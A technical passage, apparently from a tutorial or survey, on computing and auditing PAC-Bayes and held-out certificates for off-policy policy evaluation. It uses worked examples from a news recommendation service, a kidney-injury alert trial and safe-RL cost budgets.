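The errors in the weights and the mixing time are more serious, but an analyst who can collect new episodes after training can avoid both. The analyst can draw a new policy from Q for each of 100 episodes and average the returns. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, as it did to the service's rollouts, and gives a deduction of 10.7 when δ = 0.1 and rewards are between 0 and 1.

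## Computing the certificate and deciding whether to deploy

A certificate is valid only if the analyst makes the choices behind it in the right order. In the procedure below, the first four steps come before anyone opens the certification data, and each step leaves something for an auditor to check.

1. Write down the current policy, the decision rule, δ and the dates on which to calculate the certificate. If δ must cover several estimates, give each one a share. The auditor needs this plan and proof of its date.
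2. Separate the certification records from those that will inform the prior. The auditor needs both lists of records, the propensities, and the logging policy's code, which shows the smallest probability it can give to an action.
3. Choose the estimator and the bound, including any clipping threshold and fixed temperature. The auditor needs the formula and the derivation of B.
4. Freeze the prior P and save its parameters. The auditor needs the saved file, its date and a list of the data that went into it.
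5. Choose the posterior Q with any training method and any records. The auditor needs only the final parameters, because the bound holds for every Q.
6. Calculate KL(Q‖P). The auditor can repeat this from the two sets of parameters.
7. Estimate V̂(Q) on the certification records. If this involves drawing rules from Q, the auditor needs the number of draws, the random seed and the allowance for sampling error.
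8. Put V̂(Q), KL, n, B and δ into the bound, and report the result together with these five inputs.
9. Compare the result with the current policy's value, or with an upper limit on that value if it is an estimate.

In step 5, it helps to choose a Q that is easy to sample from. The Gibbs posterior maximises the basic bound, but for a neural network the analyst can usually sample from it only approximately. In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023), a Gaussian with independent coordinates almost always gave better certificates for one loss than approximate samples from the Gibbs posterior did.

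### Averaging over a finite number of draws

V̂(Q) is an average over every rule that Q can produce. Sometimes the analyst can calculate it almost exactly. For linear scores with independent Gaussian coefficients, Sakhi and colleagues reduce the probability of each action to a one-dimensional integral:

π(a|x) = the average over a standard normal ε of the product, over all other actions a′, of Φ( ε + φ(x)ᵀ(μₐ − μₐ′) / (σ‖φ(x)‖) ).

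Here φ(x) is the vector of context features, μₐ is the vector of mean coefficients for action a, σ is the coefficients' standard deviation and Φ is the normal distribution function. Standard numerical methods evaluate this integral very accurately.

For a neural network, the analyst normally draws m sets of weights from Q and averages their estimates. The result, V̂ₘ, can be too high by chance, and the certificate has to allow for this. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) applies the kl inequality a second time, to the draws. In terms of rewards, with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

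kl( V̂ₘ/B ‖ V̂(Q)/B ) ≤ ln(2/δ′) / m.

The analyst finds the smallest V̂(Q) that satisfies this inequality and puts it into the main bound. The total failure probability is then δ + δ′. With an average of 0.50, B = 10 and δ′ = 0.01, the allowance is large unless there are very many draws.

| Draws from Q | Lower limit on V̂(Q) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 |
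| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

The inequality allows for a few rare rules having estimates near 10 while all the others have estimates near 0. In practice the estimates usually vary much less. If the estimates from 10,000 draws have a standard deviation of 0.04, an inequality that uses the observed variance subtracts only about 0.014.

Another solution is to draw new weights for each record. Running the same 100 networks on 10,000 records takes a million evaluations but gives only 100 independent draws. If each record gets its own 100 draws, the same number of evaluations gives a million independent terms, and the lower limit rises from 0.08 to 0.49. *MAGDrop* (2025), a paper on a training method for neural networks, also samples separately for each example to calculate its certificates.

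Some published certificates were computed from very few draws. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) first used 10 draws from Q, then repeated part of the evaluation with 1,000 draws and a correction for sampling error. The certificates remained non-vacuous on all five tasks where the method had succeeded. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* compares three such corrections. The one based on a normal approximation gave the tightest certificates, but it reaches its stated confidence only as the number of draws tends to infinity.

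### The decision rule

Sakhi and colleagues define the guaranteed improvement, which for rewards is the certificate minus the current policy's value. If it is positive, they deploy the new policy. Otherwise they keep the current policy and continue collecting data.

With the kl bound, the service's certificate at 10,000 records is 0.396, so the service keeps its old policy, whose value is 0.40. With 20,000 records and the same estimate and KL, the certificate is 0.424 and the service deploys the new policy. The certificate passes 0.40 at a little over 11,000 records. At 10,000 records, the service would also have deployed the new policy if the estimate had been 0.505 instead of 0.500.

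The estimate will probably change as data accumulate. Suppose the logging policy chose uniformly among ten actions, and the new policy is fixed with a KL of 5. If the new policy's true value is 0.50, the certificate at 20,000 records exceeds 0.40 for about 95 per cent of possible logs. If its true value is 0.45, the certificate exceeds 0.40 for only about 5 per cent, so the rule often rejects real but modest improvements. At that value, an even chance of passing requires about 45,000 records.

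δ limits how often the rule wrongly approves a policy, but it does not limit the share of deployed policies that are worse than the ones they replace. If a company certifies 100 separate policies and none is an improvement, about five could pass by chance, and every deployment would be a mistake.

#### Looking more than once

If the service plans certificates at both 10,000 and 20,000 records, it can give each a failure probability of 0.025. This lowers the two figures to 0.393 and 0.422 but does not change the decisions.

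A service can use the online bound by Haddouche and Sakhi to check a learned posterior continuously. For policies fixed in advance, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. The sequences allow logging policies that change over time, and they adapt to the observed variance of doubly robust scores.

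#### When the current policy's value is an estimate

If the current policy produced the log, the average logged reward estimates its value without weights. Sakhi and colleagues treat that value as known, apart from an error that shrinks like 1/√n. When certificates are this close to 0.40, that error can change the decision.

The simplest correction is to require the certificate to exceed an upper limit on the current value. Suppose the service plans two looks with a failure probability of 0.025 each. It splits each 0.025 into 0.015 for the certificate, 0.005 for the draws from Q and 0.005 for the current value. The table gives the results at 20,000 records, with 100 draws for each record and the upper limit on the current value computed from Hoeffding's inequality.

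| Item | No allowances | All allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the new policy | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Certificate | 0.424 | 0.416 |
| Current policy's value | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| Guaranteed improvement | 0.024 | 0.004 |

The service still deploys, but only just.

The analyst can also bound the gain directly, using the terms (w − 1)r as in Haddouche and Sakhi's adjusted method. Logarithmic smoothing still works for these terms because none is below −1. If the current policy chose uniformly among ten actions, then with a single look and an exact V̂(Q), this method guarantees a gain of 0.020 at 10,000 records. Separate logarithmic and Hoeffding limits at δ/2 each would guarantee less than 0.001. An analyst who had chosen the direct bound in advance could have deployed without waiting for more data, but switching to it after the kl bound failed would require a further share of δ.

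#### Which data to collect next

In a close case, the service can freeze the new policy and log decisions from an equal mixture of the new and old policies, which can settle the case better than more records from the old policy. If the old policy is uniform over ten actions and the new one is deterministic, the mixture takes the new policy's action with probability 0.55, so no weight exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With an estimate of 0.50, a kl test on 1,000 such records gives a lower limit of 0.439. That is higher than the PAC-Bayes certificate from 20,000 old records, but about half of the 1,000 decisions come from a policy that the service has not yet certified.

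*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) develops this idea for several candidates, using one data set collected under a mixture of their policies. Its error bound contains the term ln(2K/δ) for K candidates. With δ = 0.05, this term is 3.7 for one candidate and 8.3 for 100. The analyst can use earlier planning data to choose the mixture, provided the evaluation records are new.

### Testing a frozen policy on held-out records

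The main alternative to PAC-Bayes is an ordinary held-out test. The analyst trains on part of the log, freezes a policy and evaluates it on the rest. There is no prior, no posterior and no KL term, and the policy can be a single deterministic network. For M frozen candidates and n′ held-out records, the kl inequality becomes

kl( V̂/B ‖ V/B ) ≤ ln(M/δ) / n′.

It also omits the ln(2√n) term in the PAC-Bayes version. The table shows the lower limits for the service's 10,000 records, assuming the best candidate still has an estimated value of 0.50.

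| Records held out | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.349 | 0.307 | 0.276 |
| 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.357 | 0.332 |
| 5,000 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.389 |

The PAC-Bayes certificate from the whole log is 0.396. Testing up to 38 candidates on half the log gives a higher limit and would justify deploying a policy that the PAC-Bayes bound rejects. Testing on a fifth of the log gives a limit slightly below 0.396, even with only one candidate.

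Assuming equal estimates favours the held-out test for two reasons. First, a policy trained on 5,000 records is likely to be worse than one trained on 10,000, and if its held-out estimate is below about 0.465, the PAC-Bayes certificate is higher. Second, PAC-Bayes can use an estimate inflated by training, because the KL term corrects for the search, but a held-out estimate is not inflated in this way. In the earlier example where noise accounted for about a quarter of the variance between rules, a policy with an estimate of 0.50 had a true value of 0.47. An estimate of 0.47 on 5,000 held-out records gives a lower limit of 0.400, almost the same as the PAC-Bayes certificate.

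With logarithmic smoothing, which has no ln(2√n) term, the comparison has a simple form. For equal estimates, the held-out test wins if the share of records held out is above

ln(M/δ) / ( KL + ln(1/δ) ).

For the service, this share is 37 per cent with one candidate and 66 per cent with ten. If the KL divergence were 200, holding out 1.5 per cent would be enough for one candidate. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when data are scarce, the prior is good and the analyst wants to compare many policies. For a large network with a poor prior, the held-out test is usually better.

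*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes the same trade-off in control, where moving data from training to testing tightens the bound but worsens the design. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measured it for language models used as judges, holding out between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the data. When the held-out share was small, PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter than held-out bounds on all four benchmarks, by up to 0.27. Held-out bounds became tighter at a share of about 10 per cent on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third. On the fourth, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other.

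For neural networks more generally, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds as significantly weaker than held-out estimates. On harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, according to the paper, the usual approach amounts to a more complicated train-test split, because most of the learning happens while training the prior and the bound then does little more than test that prior on the remaining records.

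### The experiments in the 2022 bandit survey

Flynn and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these bounds for bandit problems. They used two simulated problems, one with 1,000 records and no contexts, and the other with 10,000 records that included contexts. For each bound, they searched for the policy with the highest certificate. The kl bound gave both the highest certificates and the best policies, and its advantage grew as they raised the number of actions from 2 to 50. Clipping helped only when the logging policy was not uniform.

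In experiments comparing ways of building the prior, training it on half the data worked best in the problem with contexts. In the problem without contexts, no method beat a uniform prior, which is unsurprising because the KL from a uniform prior cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. Differentially private priors, which may use the certification data if they depend only weakly on each record, gained almost nothing because the penalty for using the data had cancelled the benefit by the time the prior was informative. A bound based on the stability of the learning method was vacuous, with average values below −3.6. For a Bernstein-type bound, a temperature fixed in advance did better than one chosen by splitting the data or searching a grid.

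Flynn and colleagues then built a complete method for neural network policies. It uses the first half of the log to train a Gaussian prior and choose the clipping threshold, and the second half to train Q and calculate the kl bound. They tested it on four classification data sets converted to logged decisions, each with 10 or 11 actions and 4,496 to 46,807 records. The policies earned competitive rewards. On PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits, the expected reward was 0.94 and the bound was 0.91.

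That result almost certainly comes from their informative logging policy, which often took the right action. With uniform logging and weights of 10, the kl bound would subtract about 0.16 on half of the PenDigits log, even with a KL of zero. They also approximated V̂(Q) with 100 draws and mentioned no correction. Even with weights of at most 1, the worst-case allowance for 100 draws at δ′ = 0.01 would lower an estimate of 0.94 to 0.83. So 0.91 is good evidence of a small gap, but not quite a guarantee.

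The method's bounds were tighter than those of two held-out baselines in almost every case, but the baselines were weaker than they needed to be. Each used only a fifth of the data to test six candidates. One used Hoeffding's inequality, and the other used a variance-based bound whose last term, as printed, is three times the standard one. On half of the PenDigits log, the PAC-Bayes bound has a penalty of 7.9 nats before the KL term is added, compared with 4.8 for a kl test of six candidates. The experiments showed that PAC-Bayes can give useful certificates for neural network policies, but not that it beats a well-designed held-out test.

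### Confidence limits for a fixed policy

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is the usual name for methods that put a lower limit on one policy's value using another policy's data. Some recent methods use a betting argument. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the average weighted reward is above z. On each record, the gambler's money grows or shrinks by the factor

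1 + ν( wr/z − 1 ),

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. If the policy's true value is z, the game is fair and the expected final amount is 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with at least 1/δ is then no more than δ. The lower limit is the largest z for which the gambler finishes with at least 1/δ.

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses this kind of limit on held-out data to check whether a new policy is an improvement. It averages the final amounts over several values of ν and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of candidates. The method is closely related to logarithmic smoothing, because setting ν = tz/(1 + tz) turns the gambler's factor into (1 + twr)/(1 + tz), the factor in the logarithmic bound.

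Many other methods rely on a normal approximation. For a frozen deterministic rule tested on 5,000 of the service's records under uniform logging, this gives a lower limit of 0.45, compared with 0.428 from the kl inequality. Every term is either 0 or 10, so the analyst can check the approximation against an exact binomial limit, which is also about 0.45. The approximation can be less reliable with unequal weights or adaptive policies. According to *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026), existing off-policy intervals often have much lower coverage than stated when the evaluated policy is adaptive. The paper proposes fitting a simulator to the log and allowing for the simulator's errors. This avoids importance weights, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

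Better estimators also shorten these intervals. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) combines several estimators into one with lower variance. On recommendation data from a fashion retailer, the combined estimator's interval was 47 per cent as wide as the best single estimator's, a reduction that would otherwise take about four and a half times as many records. According to the paper, the combined estimator can behave erratically in finite samples. *PERRY* (2025) constructs intervals from both real and synthetic data. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives bounds for a fixed policy when overlap fails. These bounds depend on quantities calculated from the log instead of the largest possible weight.

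### Value estimates without a guarantee

For policies that act over many steps, weights can become so large that every bound based on them is useless. A common alternative is to learn a model of the environment and use it to predict the policy's return. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) presents SOReL, which trains an ensemble of models to represent uncertainty about the environment. It runs the policy in these models and uses the median return as its prediction and the spread of returns as a measure of reliability.

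On simulated robot tasks, SOReL's average prediction error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation, a standard method that predicts returns without modelling the environment. The true return stayed within the predicted range once Fellows and colleagues had calibrated the models. However, that range is not a certificate, because it is reliable only if the models are good enough and the ensemble represents their errors. If the models all share an error, their predictions can be close to one another but far from any return the policy will achieve.

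Before certification, an analyst can still use such predictions to discard weak candidates, which reduces the number that a held-out test must correct for, or to choose a policy for a limited trial.

### Deploying the average parameter

Practitioners often deploy the mean of Q, which the certificate for the Gibbs policy does not cover. *MAGDrop*, for example, gives bounds for the Gibbs predictor but reports accuracies only for the mean.

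In some cases, a certificate for the Gibbs policy also gives a weaker guarantee for the mean rule, which always uses the mean parameter of Q. Suppose there are two actions, scores are linear in the parameters and Q is Gaussian. In each context, the Gibbs policy then picks the mean rule's action at least half the time, so its expected loss, 1 − V, is at least half the mean rule's. A certificate L for the Gibbs policy therefore guarantees that the mean rule's value is at least 2L − 1. A certificate of 0.91 becomes 0.82, but the service's 0.424 becomes vacuous. With ten actions and equal independent noise on their scores, the Gibbs policy may pick the mean rule's action only a tenth of the time, so the mean rule's loss could be ten times as large as the Gibbs policy's. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) studies guarantees for majority votes in more detail.

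The transfer is much easier when the cost is a convex function of the parameters. By Jensen's inequality, the cost at the mean parameter is then at most the average cost under Q, so an upper bound on the average also bounds the cost at the mean. For example, if the cost is θ² and Q has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the average cost is 5 and the cost at the mean is 4.

Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, uses this property for linear control systems with quadratic costs. The usual parameters of a controller do not give a convex cost, so Herceg works with parameters that describe how the whole system responds to disturbances. For any fixed disturbance, the cost is then convex and quadratic. Let Σ be the covariance of Q, and let G and Ĝ be the matrices of the quadratic terms in the true and observed average costs. The average costs under Q exceed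 the costs at the mean by tr(GΣ) and tr(ĜΣ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Substituting these into the PAC-Bayes bound gives

true cost at the mean ≤ observed cost at the mean + PAC-Bayes penalty + tr( (Ĝ − G)Σ ).

The KL is finite because the bound uses Q with nonzero spread, even though the engineer deploys only Q's mean. Since G is unknown, Herceg replaces the last term with an upper limit based on how accurately the data determine the covariance of the disturbances. This limit has its own failure probability. The theorem also assumes that the disturbances are Gaussian with mean zero.

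Herceg tested the method on a simple simulated system with 110 free parameters. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) on 5,000 new disturbance sequences over 20 repetitions. Ridge regression here means minimising the observed cost plus a penalty on large parameters.

| Training sequences | Lowest observed cost | Ridge regression | Mean of the PAC-Bayes posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 4.96 | 3.22 |
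| 40 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.23 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

The bound was therefore a useful training objective when data were scarce. However, the calculation set the limit on the covariance error using the true variance of the disturbances, which an engineer would not usually know.

The service's problem lacks this convex structure because its rules choose the action with the highest score, so a small change in the parameters can switch the action and change the reward abruptly. The service can keep its certificate by running the Gibbs policy. Recording the random seed for each request lets engineers reproduce every decision. To use the mean rule instead, the service can freeze that rule and test it on records that were not used to choose Q.

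## Checking a certificate and recognising a bad one

A certificate can be false even when the arithmetic is right, because the proof relies on assumptions about the data that do not appear in the formula. If one of them is wrong, the bound can fail in most logs instead of one in twenty, and the reported figure may still look reasonable. An auditor therefore has to check the records as well as the calculation.

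### Certification data in the prior

If P depends on the certification data, the proof's limit on the average of exp(h(θ)) under the prior no longer holds. Flynn and colleagues write out what is left. In place of the range term λB²/(8n), the deduction contains

(1/λ) ln E[ average over θ drawn from P of exp( λ(V̂(θ) − V(θ)) ) ],

where P now changes with the log. This term can be large, because P may favour exactly those rules that the log overestimates.

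A leak can produce a plausible certificate. In the earlier example, 1,000 rules were all worth 0.40, and the highest estimate among them was about 0.46. With a uniform prior, the rule with that estimate has a KL of 6.9 and a logarithmic certificate of 0.37. If the analyst instead puts the whole prior on that rule because this log ranked it first, the KL is zero and the certificate is 0.41, which is above the true value.

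An auditor can compare the prior's estimated value, V̂(P), on the certification records with its estimate on another clean log. If P is independent of the certification records, the two should agree apart from sampling noise. In the example, V̂(P) would be 0.46 on the certification records and about 0.40 on new ones. The auditor should also check for users who appear in both sets of records and for preprocessing that used all the data. In their simulations, Ishikawa and Tamano standardise the covariates with the learning sample, so a prior over the standardised coefficients corresponds to slightly different rules in each sample. The effect is probably tiny, and taking the means and spreads from other records would remove it.

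The simplest repair is to rebuild the prior without the certification records, or to certify on records collected after the analyst froze the prior. Another is to build the prior with a differentially private algorithm, so that changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η. The analyst then replaces ln(1/δ) with

nη²/2 + η√( n ln(4/δ)/2 ) + ln(2/δ).

For the service, this adds 2.7 nats when η = 0.01 and more than 65 nats when η = 0.1.

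### The best of many certificates

The guarantee still holds if the analyst searches freely over Q, but not if they also search over priors, estimators, clipping thresholds, bounds or end dates. An analyst who tries 20 combinations at δ = 0.05 and reports the highest certificate has no guarantee, since the 20 failure probabilities can add up to 1. Warning signs include an odd setting, such as a clipping threshold of 0.37, and the lack of a dated plan. If the analyst kept count, they can correct for the search by giving each of the 20 attempts a failure probability of 0.05/20, which lowers the service's kl certificate only from 0.396 to 0.385. If nobody knows how many attempts there were, the analyst needs new records.

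Some selection remains even when the analyst follows the plan, because people act only on the certificates that pass. Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured this effect in *Certified Safety Curation* for certificates stating that at most a quarter of the episodes in a training set exceeded a cost budget. They redrew the sample behind each certificate thousands of times, with δ = 0.1. In the simulated navigation task PointGoal1, 65 per cent of the draws produced a certificate, and 7 per cent of those certificates were false. In PointGoal2, 5 per cent of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

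The guarantee held in both tasks, because the overall chance of issuing a false certificate was below 5 per cent. But the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as δ divided by the probability of issuing one. This limit is 15 per cent for PointGoal1 and gives no protection for PointGoal2. A report should therefore estimate how often the procedure would issue a certificate.

### A range that nobody enforces

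The service can use B = 10 only if the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 0.1. Suppose a forgotten exception in the code lets one action's probability fall to 0.0001, and a new rule with a true value of 0.40 always takes that action. In about a third of logs with 10,000 records, the action appears at least once with a reward, and each such record adds 1 to V̂. With B = 10 and no KL term, the certificate is then at least 0.88, which is above the true value, so the bound fails in about a third of logs instead of a twentieth.

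A weighted reward above B proves that the range is wrong, but two thirds of the logs in this example would contain no such reward. The auditor should therefore look in the logging code for the line that enforces the minimum probability. If there isn't one and the rewards are non-negative, the analyst can use clipping or logarithmic smoothing. The auditor should check the limits on rewards in the same way, because a counter that records two clicks as a reward of 2 also breaks the range. PB-SAC's certificates depend on a similar assumption about weighted rewards.

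### Wrong or missing propensities

Software can record a propensity too early, before a later step removes unavailable articles and shares their probability among the rest. In the following example, the log gives article C a propensity of 0.2, but the site showed it with probability 0.4. Thirty per cent of readers click on C, and the new policy always shows it. The deduction uses B = 5 and the service's KL and δ.

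| Quantity | With the recorded 0.2 | With the true 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Showings of C in 10,000 records | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Clicks on C | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Weight of each showing | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average weight | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Estimated value | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Certificate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The service would replace a policy worth 0.40 with one worth 0.30. More data would not help, because the estimate converges to 0.60.

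The average weight reveals the error. For any rule fixed in advance, correct weights average 1 under overlap. If the propensity of 0.2 were right, the average over 10,000 records would have a standard error of 0.02, so chance could not plausibly explain an average of 2.0. The auditor can run this check for rules such as "always show A" and "always show B", and should repeat it within groups of contexts, because errors can cancel. Suppose a quarter of contexts have a recorded propensity of 0.2 and a true one of 0.4, and the rest have a recorded propensity of 0.3 and a true one of 0.2. The overall average weight is exactly 1. But if readers click 60 per cent of the time in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the estimate is 0.40 when the true value is 0.30.

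A certificate L can still be used if the true propensity is never more than κ times the recorded one. With plain weights and non-negative rewards, the expected estimate is then at most κV, so L/κ is a valid lower bound on V. In the table, κ is 2 and L is 0.50, which gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the true value of 0.30. Recorded propensities that are too high only make a plain estimate too low, so the original bound still holds.

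When propensities are missing, the analyst may be able to recover them by running the saved logging code on the saved contexts. Deleting the incomplete records is safe only if, given the context, the gaps are unrelated to the action and the reward. Even then, the certificate covers only the mix of contexts that remains.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are strong and half are weak, and the records do not show which. Strong patients recover 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent, whether or not they take a certain drug. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of strong patients and 20 per cent of weak ones, so its overall propensity is 0.5. The estimated value of treating everyone is 0.68, but the true value is 0.50. With 10,000 records, B = 2 and a KL of 5, the certificate is 0.64, which is also above the true value.

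Here the average weight is 1, so the previous check finds nothing. A better check applies the same weights to something the drug cannot affect, such as a test result from before treatment. If the weighted average differs from the plain average over all patients, the treated patients were different from the start. Even if the two averages match, there may still be a hidden cause.

Research on electronic alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, may be a real example. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a later trial, seven of ten non-randomised studies found that alerts improved patients' outcomes. Three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly some harm. Hidden differences between the patients are one possible explanation for the conflicting results.

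The most reliable fix is to randomise the decisions. Otherwise the analyst can again divide by κ, which is now the largest ratio of the probability of treatment, given everything the doctor saw, to the recorded propensity. In the example, κ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so 0.64/1.6 = 0.40 is a valid bound. The analyst cannot work out κ from the data, so someone who knows how the doctors decide has to judge it.

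### Actions the log never contains

An average weight below 1 suggests that the new policy sometimes takes actions the logging policy never took. If a rule fixed in advance has an average weight of 0.8, about a fifth of its decisions are of this kind. Under uniform logging over ten actions, the standard error of that average would be only about 0.03 for 10,000 records, so a shortfall of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

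If the policy chooses actions that are missing from the log, a certificate from plain weights remains valid, but one from doubly robust scores may not be. For example, if the reward model predicts 0.9 for an unseen article that would earn 0.1, and the policy shows it to a fifth of readers, the estimate is 0.16 too high. The analyst can restrict the policy to actions in the log, set the model's prediction to zero for the others, or collect records in which the missing actions are chosen with a known probability.

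### Changed users and changed environments

V is the policy's value on the original mix of users, so it is no longer the relevant value when that mix changes. Suppose the service deploys a learned policy with a certified value of at least 0.424, and later a tenth of its decisions concern readers in a new country. The certificate then guarantees only that the value is at least 0.9 × 0.424 ≈ 0.38. The current policy's value of 0.40 is also for the old mix, so a fair comparison needs both policies' values on the new one.

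If known groups have changed only in size, the analyst can multiply each record's weight by its group's new share divided by its old share. Doubling a group's share doubles its weights and may double B. Comparing incoming contexts with those in the log can reveal a change in users, but the service needs rewards from after deployment to detect a change in what users like. If the first 1,000 decisions earn an average of 0.36, Hoeffding's inequality puts the policy's current value below 0.40 with 95 per cent confidence. This contradicts the certified lower bound of 0.424, so either an assumption is false or one of the two bounds has failed by chance.

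The policy can also cause the change. Suppose half of a site's visits come from readers who click on sensational headlines 70 per cent of the time, and half from readers who click 30 per cent of the time. A policy that favours such headlines has a value of 0.50. If the first group tires of them and shrinks to a quarter of visits, the value falls to 0.40. The importance weights do not correct for this. Typically, reward falls the longer readers are exposed to the policy.

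The service can capture such effects by assigning each user to one policy for several months and treating the user's whole history as one data point, so the sample size is the number of users. If users affect each other, for instance by competing for limited stock, the service has to randomise whole markets.

### Rewards that overstate the benefit

A site can count clicks easily, but it may care about whether readers found an article worthwhile. The bounds so far certify the recorded reward R, which may differ from the reward that matters, R*. PROWL adds an assumption that links the two. For every record there is a known allowance U, which may depend on the context, the action and the recorded reward, such that

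R* ≥ R − U

with probability 1. Ishikawa and Tamano call U a one-sided reward certificate. They replace R with the conservative reward max(R − U, 0), which never exceeds R* because R* cannot be negative. Any lower bound on the expected conservative reward is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's true value.

An allowance can change which policy looks best. Suppose 50 per cent of readers click a sensational headline and 45 per cent click an ordinary one. Subtracting allowances of 0.2 and 0.05 per click gives conservative values of 0.40 and 0.43, so the ordinary headline ranks higher. If the allowance U depends only on the context and never exceeds the reward, it lowers every policy's value equally and does not change the ranking.

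Ishikawa and Tamano tested PROWL in two simulations. In the first, both treatments had the same allowance, and PROWL did about as well as the best standard methods. In the second, the recorded reward was far too high for the treatment, especially among vulnerable patients. As this error grew, methods trained on the recorded reward lost more value, while PROWL stayed close to the best possible rule. The other methods improved when given the conservative reward, but PROWL still did better when the uncertainty was high.

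However, PROWL received the exact allowance, U, from the simulator. In the second simulation, the treatment's reward was inflated by a random fraction of U that averaged 0.875, so subtracting U corrected the inflation almost exactly. The fraction averaged only 0.17 for the control, but its allowances were small. The result shows the benefit of knowing where a reward is misleading, which is hard to find out in practice.

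### The kidney-injury alert trial

For real data, Ishikawa and Tamano used a trial by Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), reported in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. The public data set, *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), covers 6,030 patients in four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals. The main result, according to an NHS summary, was that 21.3 per cent of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9 per cent of those without alerts. Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6 per cent of the others.

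The reward in the PROWL analysis is 0.60 for survival, plus 0.25 for avoiding dialysis and 0.15 for avoiding worse kidney injury. Since people may disagree about these weights, the first can vary by up to 0.10 and each of the others by up to 0.05, as long as they add up to 1. The conservative reward uses the permitted weights that give the patient's outcome the lowest reward. A patient who dies without dialysis or worse kidney injury has a recorded reward of 0.40 and a conservative reward of 0.30. The table gives estimates from held-out patients.

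| Rule | Conservative value | Patients avoiding all three events | Deaths | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0.905 | 79.7% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Always alert | 0.900 | 78.3% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Q-learning (outcome regression), conservative reward | 0.904 | 79.4% | 8.6% | 50% |
| PROWL, U = 0 | 0.904 | 79.4% | 8.6% | 51% |
| PROWL | 0.904 | 79.5% | 8.6% | 50% |

Ishikawa and Tamano call the gains over the other learned rules modest, but the data do not really establish any gain. Their standard errors of about 0.001 measure variation between 30 splits of the same patients. A simple event rate among the roughly 3,000 patients in one arm has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, several times the differences between the learned rules. Never alerting was at least as good as every learned rule on all the measures in the table.

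The overall value also does not show the problem at the non-teaching hospitals. PROWL still recommends alerts for about 30 per cent of their highest-risk patients, compared with 34 to 35 per cent for Q-learning. The trial also cannot show how doctors would respond to alerts for every patient, since it sent them for only about half.

In this application, the allowance holds by construction if the true weights lie within the permitted limits and the hospital recorded the outcomes correctly. It covers disagreement about values but not recording errors. A laboratory instrument with a known maximum error could supply a similar allowance. Clicks have no such limit, because any single click may have been worthless. The only allowance certain to hold is therefore 1 per click, which makes every certificate vacuous.

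Ishikawa and Tamano allow the analyst to learn U from a separate sample. If the learned U is valid with probability 0.95 and the bound holds with probability 0.95, the joint guarantee is about 90 per cent. But a sample cannot prove that an inequality always holds. If 1,000 followed-up cases contain no violation, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 0.3 per cent of cases violate it. If propensities can be as low as 0.1, a new policy might choose the affected actions up to ten times as often, so subtracting 0.03 from the service's certificate would cover the remaining risk. The follow-up cases must be separate from the certification data, because searching those data for the smallest plausible U would also be leakage.

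### Average value and rare harm

A certificate for the average can be correct for a policy that sometimes does serious damage. In Haroon and Fleming's study of simulated robots, each task has a budget for the average cost per episode, where cost counts events such as entering a hazardous area. In the CarGoal2 task, the trained policies had an average cost of 17.3, and the upper confidence limit of 24.1 was within the budget of 25. Yet the 90 per cent upper limit on the share of individual episodes over budget was 26 per cent.

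The same was true across all 15 tasks. Even when an oracle removed every over-budget episode from the training data, the pooled upper limit on the share of the policies' episodes that went over budget was 24.3 per cent. With 7,500 episodes, the limit is close to the observed rate. The limit was 22.4 per cent for Haroon and Fleming's own method and 62.7 per cent for policies trained on all the data. A policy can therefore stay within budget on average and still exceed it in a large share of episodes.

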